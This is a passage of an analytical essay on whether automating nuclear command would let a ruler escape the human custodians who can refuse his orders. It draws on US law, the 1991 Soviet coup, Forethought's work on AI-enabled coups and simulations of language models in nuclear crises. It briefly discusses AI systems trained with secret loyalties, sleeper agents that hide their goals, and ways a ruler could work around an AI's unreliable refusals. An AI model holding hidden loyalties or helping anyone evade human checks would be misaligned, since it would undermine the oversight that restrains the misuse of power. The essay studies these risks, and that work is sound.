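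This wording is unusual because it covers the people who carry out the order. Sending a president's decision straight from a computer to the missiles would break the principle, because no human action would follow the decision. But the section does not specify how many people must act or whether they may refuse, so one officer pressing one button as ordered might be enough.

The provision is also legally weak. Congress passed it as a statement of policy, used the word "should," and attached no penalty or enforcement procedure. It applies only to AI. A relay that launches missiles whenever it receives a valid code uses no AI, so the military could install one without violating the provision, even though the effect on the launch crews would be the same.

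The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a person can meet this requirement without controlling the weapon manually, for example by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. If the same reasoning applied to nuclear weapons, a president's decision could supply all the human judgement required.

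The directive is easier to change than a law. The deputy secretary of defense can waive its review process for an urgent military need, although Congress now requires notice within 30 days. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. His memorandum called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." This requirement would stop a machine from acting against the president's wishes, but it would not help an officer who wanted to refuse to carry them out.

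Congress was considering a stricter rule in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the next annual defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee did not include Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

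The draft also contains general rules for autonomous weapons, which would require systems to let human operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses. If these rules covered nuclear command, they would protect something close to a veto. The House version puts more emphasis on identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. That is a weaker safeguard, because an officer can be responsible for a system he has no practical means of stopping.

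A Senate vote to take up the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the full House had passed with the Senate committee's draft.

If the ban became law as drafted, it would clearly forbid an American Dead Hand in which AI decided whether to retaliate. It is less clear whether the ban would prevent machines from replacing launch crews, because crews carry out a decision the president has already made, and a machine doing their job would arguably not be making a "decision to initiate" anything. A president could therefore comply with the ban by making the launch decision himself, even if no human below him could refuse to carry it out.

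## 2025 and 2026: Would automation free a ruler from the people who hold the weapons?

A ruler who makes the launch decision himself and leaves the rest to machines no longer needs officers willing to carry it out. The question of whether this would help him stay in power grew out of a wider debate about coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. AI systems that surpass human experts could do the same work and be loyal to one person.

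The main text of the report does not discuss nuclear weapons. Its examples are robot soldiers, drones and government offices, so applying the argument to a nuclear arsenal is an inference. It would go like this:

1. A ruler cannot guard, maintain, unlock and fire nuclear weapons by himself, so he depends on custodians.
2. Custodians can refuse his orders or start taking orders from somebody else.
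3. Machines that obey only him could do the custodians' work.
4. He would then keep the arsenal whatever the custodians thought of him, and one check on his power would disappear.

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 supports the first two steps. Officers took away President Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase and never gave one to Gennady Yanayev, who claimed to have replaced him.

The third step covers both firing the weapons and looking after them. Firing needs hardly any AI, as Perimeter showed, but guarding and maintaining warheads would take robots that could replace skilled people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and might cost less than $1 once factories made them in large numbers, but it acknowledges that matching humans at every task will take significant technical progress. A ruler could therefore do without launch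 crews, who can block a launch within minutes, long before he could do without guards and technicians, whose veto works more slowly.

The fourth step depends on what the custodians might do. They could refuse to fire, which protects the people in the target area, or recognise a rival as the lawful leader, which can help to end a ruler's career. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP), Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why recognition matters. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most of them try to join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won, or call the generals together, declare that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can be enough for a coup if the other soldiers cannot tell what their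 colleagues think. The General Staff officers who seemed to be waiting for a winner in 1991 fit this description.

### August 1991 with obedient machines

If machines had replaced the Soviet operators, relay officers and launch crews by August 1991, the result would have depended on whose orders the machines accepted.

In one possible design, the missiles accept launch orders only from the president's terminal. Once the KGB cut the lines to Gorbachev's villa, no order could have reached them, and Defence Minister Yazov and General Moiseev, the chief of the General Staff, could not have launched anything. Nobody would have had to switch off the two men's terminals, and the service commanders would not have needed a pact to block the plotters. This would have been a firmer barrier than the real one, which depended on officers who might have changed their minds if the coup had gone better.

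But the machines would have responded to signals from a terminal that sat in a guesthouse surrounded by armed KGB guards. The KGB also controlled the telephone lines and could restore them when it chose. If the plotters had captured a working terminal and forced Gorbachev to reveal whatever code it required, they could have fired the missiles. In the real system, the terminal's signal went to a command post full of officers, who could have asked questions or ignored it.

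This design therefore makes the president a much more valuable hostage. Tsypkin worried in 2004 that President Putin might be building a political system in which nuclear control was "no more secure than the president himself" against plots. Replacing human custodians with machines that obey one terminal would turn that risk into a built-in weakness.

The Soviet Union would also have been unable to retaliate for three days. To avoid that, the designers would have had to let somebody else give orders if the president disappeared. Such an arrangement is needed even for ordinary events like surgery. When Boris Yeltsin had a heart operation in 1996, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin took control of the briefcase, and Yeltsin took it back as soon as he woke from the anaesthetic. A usurper can use the same procedure to take control by saying the president is ill, as the plotters said about Gorbachev.

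In another possible design, anyone with valid credentials could launch the missiles. If the machines had accepted Yazov's and Moiseev's terminals and the General Staff's codes as sufficient, either man might have been able to launch on the first afternoon without the operators or the service commanders. Changing the codes, as Moiseev claimed to have done, would have determined who controlled the arsenal, so everyone with credentials would have had a reason to cancel the others' first.

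Machines of this kind would have removed the hesitation that helped in 1991, when the officers could delay giving Vice President Yanaev a briefcase while they watched his hands shake on television. A computer that checks only the code would accept a valid one even if the person who entered it were drunk or lacked parliament's support.

A real system would probably keep a manual mode in case the automatic equipment failed. Tsypkin's sources say the three service commanders also agreed to prevent the plotters from switching the Soviet command system to manual mode. Such a mode would give custodians back some of their power, but it would also give plotters another way to take control of the system.

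### An incumbent who refuses to leave

The argument that replacing human custodians with machines would help a ruler stay in power is strongest for a lawful president who loses an election and refuses to leave. Unlike the plotters, he already has the right terminal and valid credentials, so he does not have to steal them, and machines of either design would keep obeying him.

Human custodians can switch allegiance on the day a president's term ends. The aide with the briefcase can go to the successor, and the officers in the war room can treat the old president's codes as void. An automated system keeps accepting his orders until somebody changes its settings. If he appointed the people who can do that, or is the only person who can, he can keep control of the arsenal.

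Engineers could reduce this danger by making the ruler's credentials expire when his term does, unless a court or an electoral body renews them. He could not frighten or flatter such a machine. But he might have commissioned the system himself. He could also reasonably object that a disputed election might leave the country unable to respond to an attack. An exception for emergencies would address that objection, but it would also give him a reason to declare an emergency.

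Davidson thinks a head of state has an advantage over other plotters because he can work in the open. An American president could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, since drones have never checked whether their instructions are legal. Davidson believes such obedience would violate the intention of the Constitution, but he is not confident that its text forbids it. The argument would be easier to make about nuclear weapons, because the president can already order their use without anyone's consent. Davidson thinks the leaders of autocracies such as Russia and China have already done at least half of what an executive coup requires.

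A president who kept the arsenal in this way would still need police who obeyed him and officials who did their jobs. He would gain most abroad, because foreign governments would have to deal with him while he could fire the missiles, even if they recognised his successor. The successor could hardly promise his allies nuclear protection, or even assure an enemy that no attack was coming.

### How much of a check is there to lose?

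One objection is that the custodians' veto may already be so weak that automating it away would make little difference to a ruler. An American president has sole authority to order a launch, and the Air Force drills and screens its crews for obedience.

The best numerical evidence on this comes from surveys by the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In June 2025 the lab and the polling company YouGov asked 750 American veterans and active-duty troops to imagine being ordered to take part in the nuclear bombing of a civilian city. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that 44 percent said they would comply, 42 percent said they would refuse, and 14 percent chose "other." In the last group, one person wrote that they would "become violently ill," and many wrote that they would ask for more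 information, protest up the chain of command or resign.

The survey's margin of error of 4.3 points is too large to establish whether more people would comply or refuse. Still, the share who said they would refuse is strikingly high for a group trained to obey. Refusal at this rate would not reliably prevent a launch. If each Minuteman officer obeyed with probability 0.44, independently of the others, then by the launch-vote arithmetic for a squadron with all five centres working, any one squadron would fire with a probability of about 0.25. The chance that at least one of the nine squadrons would fire is about 0.92.

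Real launch officers would probably obey more often than the respondents. The sample included veterans, and the Air Force had not selected all of them for their willingness to launch. The question also named a civilian city, which a launch message would not do. The respondents did not risk prison for refusing or fear that enemy missiles were on the way.

The survey ran from 9 to 23 June, while Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. During those two weeks, respondents' support for the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons fell by ten percentage points. In the whole sample, 32 percent supported it. The drop suggests that a war might make some custodians more doubtful instead of more obedient.

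The lab also polled 818 active-duty troops about unlawful orders in general. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80 percent understood their duty to disobey such orders. In response to an open question, just over 40 percent gave specific examples of orders they would feel compelled to disobey, according to *When US troops refuse illegal commands* (2025), an Asia Times article by the researchers. Harming civilians was the most common example, named by 26 percent. Some respondents wrote only that they would disobey anything illegal or immoral, so troops who did not mention civilians would not necessarily obey an order to harm them.

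Troops who know they have a duty to disobey illegal orders may not act on it. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls whether they would disobey "a murkier question." Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, another printing of the researchers' article, notes that the military conditions troops to obey and does not train them in legal nuances.

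These surveys support the objection when an undisputed president gives an apparently lawful order. They did not cover what troops would do if two people claimed to be president. Soldiers in that position must first decide who their commander-in-chief is, so refusing an order need not mean disobeying him. The Soviet officers of 1991 were at least as thoroughly drilled as American ones, yet they became cautious once it was unclear who ruled. This caution is the part of the check that a ruler bent on staying in office would most want to remove, and it is probably much stronger than a crew's willingness to refuse a launch.

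### Would a ruler trust the machines?

Another objection is that rulers would never hand control of nuclear weapons to a computer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to delegate the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has authority to launch nuclear weapons. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

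That evidence is incomplete because China would probably not advertise its most sensitive nuclear projects. Leaders may also be more tempted to delegate decisions to AI than the commentary suggests. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) worry that people in power will mistake fluent AI output for reasoned, even ethical, judgement and let machines take responsibility for hard choices. Still, AI Frontiers is probably right that an ambitious autocrat would want to keep control of the launch decision.

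A ruler could keep his own power and still get rid of his custodians if machines only executed his orders. The commentary's account of China supports this. It says that Chinese leaders "very much want machines that follow the orders of humans," and specifically the orders of the man who controls the nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller distinguish automated self-defence, in which a machine may start a war, from systems that advise human decision-makers. They note that even advisory systems might displace some of the people in the chain while leaving the final decision to a human.

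AI Frontiers also argues that armed forces adopt AI to save money, time or staff, and that there is little pressure to make such savings in nuclear warfighting. That may be true of choosing targets, but it is less convincing for crews and guards, because Strategic Air Command wanted fewer Minuteman crews in the 1970s to save money. A military could remove custodians to cut its budget, and a later ruler could benefit without having planned it.

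The ruler's harder problem is that he would have to trust whoever built the machines. Forethought warns that a developer could give an AI system a secret loyalty, training it to appear obedient while serving somebody else. Researchers have demonstrated simple "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. Davidson says a secret loyalty in a prominent system would be hard to conceal with current methods, but he expects later AI to make it easier. A dictator who feared his generals would probably also fear a few programmers who could switch off his arsenal or take it over.

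A ruler might buy equipment from several suppliers and have each one inspect the others' work. Forethought recommends multiple suppliers for military AI to protect democracies from coups, and an autocrat could do the same to protect himself. But he would still need engineers to install updates, replace parts and issue new codes. Automation would leave him dependent on fewer people, each of whom might have far more power over the arsenal than a launch officer does. Some rulers would prefer that, because twenty engineers are easier to watch and reward than several thousand soldiers, while others would fear giving twenty people the power to ruin them.

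For this reason, simple machines may appeal to a ruler more than advanced AI. A relay that fires when it receives the right code cannot form a judgement about him, and his technicians can test it fairly thoroughly. It could replace relay officers and launch crews, but not guards.

### Repression and revenge

Nuclear weapons are also poor tools of repression. Automated missiles would not have helped the plotters of August 1991 when troops in Moscow refused to fire on the crowd.

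In Forethought's scenarios, a ruler gets around such troops with robots and drones that can disperse protesters or surround a government building. With enough of them, he could also surround the nuclear bases, which would make it much harder for human custodians to hand the weapons to a rival. Automating the army would thus weaken the nuclear custodians even if nobody automated nuclear command. His own police and infantry could still physically remove a ruler who automated only nuclear command, so they are the main check on entrenchment and the nuclear custodians are a secondary one.

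The secondary check still matters if foreign governments would otherwise help the ruler's opponents. A ruler who will keep control of his arsenal in a civil war can warn them to keep out, and his threat is more credible if they have no reason to hope that his officers would refuse to carry it out.

He might go further and tie an automatic strike to his own survival. North Korea's law already provides for an automatic strike to deter foreigners from killing Kim Jong Un. A ruler could use the same threat against rivals at home by announcing that the missiles would launch if anyone removed him. The argument that he keeps the decision is not enough here, because he would be dead or in a cell when the machine acted. Even an autocrat who would never let a computer overrule him while he was in power might want it to retaliate after his death or removal.

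This threat has serious weaknesses as protection against a coup. The missiles would presumably hit a foreign country, and its retaliation would kill the ruler's family and supporters along with the plotters. Foreign governments and almost everybody around the ruler would have a strong reason to disable the system. The machine would also have to distinguish a coup from a stroke, surgery or a broken cable. In August 1991, the KGB cut the telephone lines at the villa where the Soviet president was on holiday. A device that treated loss of contact with him as proof of his overthrow might have started a nuclear war.

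The threat could still work if people were unsure whether he was bluffing. Plotters who saw even a small chance that the device was real might prefer to let him die in office. The threat would deter them best if he made sure that nobody, including his successor, knew how to turn the device off, which is also why the device would be so dangerous.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If AI replaced custodians, it might itself be somewhat reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Two studies from 2026 examined how large language models, the technology behind chatbots, behave when they can choose nuclear war.

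In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against one another or copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

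At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved making concessions, even when it was losing. The table shows how often each model crossed three thresholds in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when a model played itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached full strategic war |
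|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's full-scale wars resulted from simulated accidents that made its choice more extreme. Gemini chose such a war once.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical weapons. It used them in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. The deadline games also used different crisis scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The result is still a reason not to test a machine only in calm conditions.

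Payne's results are alarming, but the set-up encouraged aggression. The states were fictional, the games had winners and losers, and in some scenarios Payne warned a model that its opportunity might not come again. Payne also made one of the leaders inclined to take risks. The study had no human players for comparison, so it does not establish that people would have shown more restraint under the same rules.

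*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found less support for nuclear weapons. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Varying the countries and some of the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five actions for a nuclear-armed state, from no escalation to nuclear use.

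The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model, and most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

The gap between 1.9 percent and Payne's 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of single answers and the second is a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one use (1 − 0.981^31). The rest of the gap probably arises because Payne's models faced an opponent who kept escalating, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time.

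Both studies cast the models as leaders or advisers. A custodian faces a different choice, because someone else has already decided to launch and the custodian can only help or refuse. How readily a model threatens enemies may not predict whether it would refuse a dictator's order. Neither study provides a refusal rate to compare with the 42 percent in the survey of troops.

Jensen and colleagues counted how often the models explicitly refused to answer on safety or ethical grounds, and found very few refusals. GLM-4.7, which gave the most unusable answers, refused 5 times out of roughly 47,600. Recommending an option in an exercise is very different from launching a missile, so these results do not prove that the models would obey a real order. But they suggest that nobody should count on a general-purpose model to object just because the subject is nuclear war.

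The models' inconsistency may matter more. When the options were shuffled each time, all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A custodian whose answer depends on the language or the order of the options does not hold a dependable veto. If a machine refused an order nine times out of ten, a ruler who could repeat the order would have a 65 percent chance of success within ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A human officer would remember that he had already refused, and his colleagues might too.

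### Machines that refuse, and machines that need several people

Engineers could try to build refusal into machines. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) discusses machines that override human instructions when they have good reason to. In one example, Briggs and Scheutz developed a procedure for evaluating commands and showed how a robot could explain why it rejected one. Mirsky and Stone proposed a framework for guide robots, which sometimes need to disobey the person they are helping.

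A guide robot can detect the car that makes an order to walk forward unsafe, but a launch machine would have to rely on the government's own sensors and reports to determine whether a nuclear strike was lawful. That depends on events thousands of kilometres away, on what the enemy intends and on whether other responses would work. A ruler who controlled this information could invent an attack to make his order appear lawful. Officers in a launch centre also rely largely on what the government tells them, but they may have heard on the radio that their president is refusing to leave office.

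Forethought suggests training military AI to follow the law and refuse orders to break it, but recognises that the law can be unclear in a constitutional crisis. If the AI follows the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain enormous power. If it defers to a committee of interpreters, the committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, somebody may find a loophole. An AI that might refuse a valid order during an attack would also make the arsenal less reliable, so generals would resist it for the same reason they resisted coded locks.

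It would be simpler to make machines require several people's consent, because the machines would only have to count approvals and check that they were genuine, not decide what was lawful. Forethought proposes that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only on orders approved by several high-ranking officials, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful ones.

Applied to nuclear weapons, this could produce a stronger veto than the American system has now. If the equipment physically could not fire without codes from, for example, the president and two officials he could not dismiss, either official's refusal would stop every missile, bomber and submarine, which no single launch crew can do today. Automation would then move the veto from the many people near the weapons to a few senior officials, who would know much more about why the president wanted to launch.

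Requiring a second signature would still pose the familiar difficulties, especially when missiles might be on the way. Three officials who owed their careers to the ruler would also be likely to agree with him. Several AI systems could not replace them if all were copies of one model, because a flaw or hidden loyalty in one would probably be in the others.

A ruler might also order engineers to reduce the number of required approvals from three to one. If the engineers could do this alone, from an office, the protection would depend on their willingness to refuse. Designers could require the same three people to approve any change, and require technicians to visit many separate sites to put it into effect. But those technicians would then be back at the weapons as custodians.

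### Signs that the human checks are going

A government that wanted to escape its custodians would probably do so gradually, and most of the steps would have innocent explanations. These changes would be the most revealing:

- One person does a job that used to require two. Official manuals could reveal this in the United States, where the Air Force publishes much of its two-person rule. But written rules are imperfect evidence, as the sleeping missile crews showed.
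- A headquarters gains the ability to fire weapons while their crews are alive and at their posts. Remote firing by itself is old. It is a worse sign if the crews lose any means of delaying or blocking it.
- Machines guard the warheads. Because guards and maintainers hold the slow veto, replacing them would do more to free a ruler than replacing another launch crew. It would also be harder to hide, since a base with far fewer soldiers needs less housing, food and transport.
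- Software decides when to consult a person. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that AI agents which choose when to seek human input take over some of the authority to make moral and legal choices. An officer could keep his title and his console but never see the cases in which he might have objected.
- The ruler's personal staff or bodyguards take over the codes, the software updates or the procedure for transferring authority to a successor. No custodian need lose his job, but the ruler's own people could now decide whom the machines obey.

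The last of these would most worry someone who studies entrenchment, and it would be among the hardest to detect. Changing the list of valid credentials doesn't alter how a missile base looks, and Western satellites missed even the command missile's role in the 1984 Perimeter test. Secrecy can also mislead a country's own leaders, as it probably did with the eight zeros.

A democracy may give more warning, because a president who wanted weapons to obey him personally would need money, contractors and legal opinions. As Davidson says, the president would probably defend the change in public as the normal chain of command. People might accept that argument, particularly during a war. Forethought expects scrutiny to weaken in a crisis and recommends publishing the rules that military AI systems follow, with secret parts removed. Legislators from all the major parties would be among those shown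 information too sensitive to publish. The legislators could then ask how many people must still act after the president gives an order, and whether any of those people can stop it.

Outsiders have few such opportunities in an autocracy. They would depend on spies, defectors, procurement records and officials who talked years later. Perimeter had been in service for almost eight years when General Korobushin described it to Hines.
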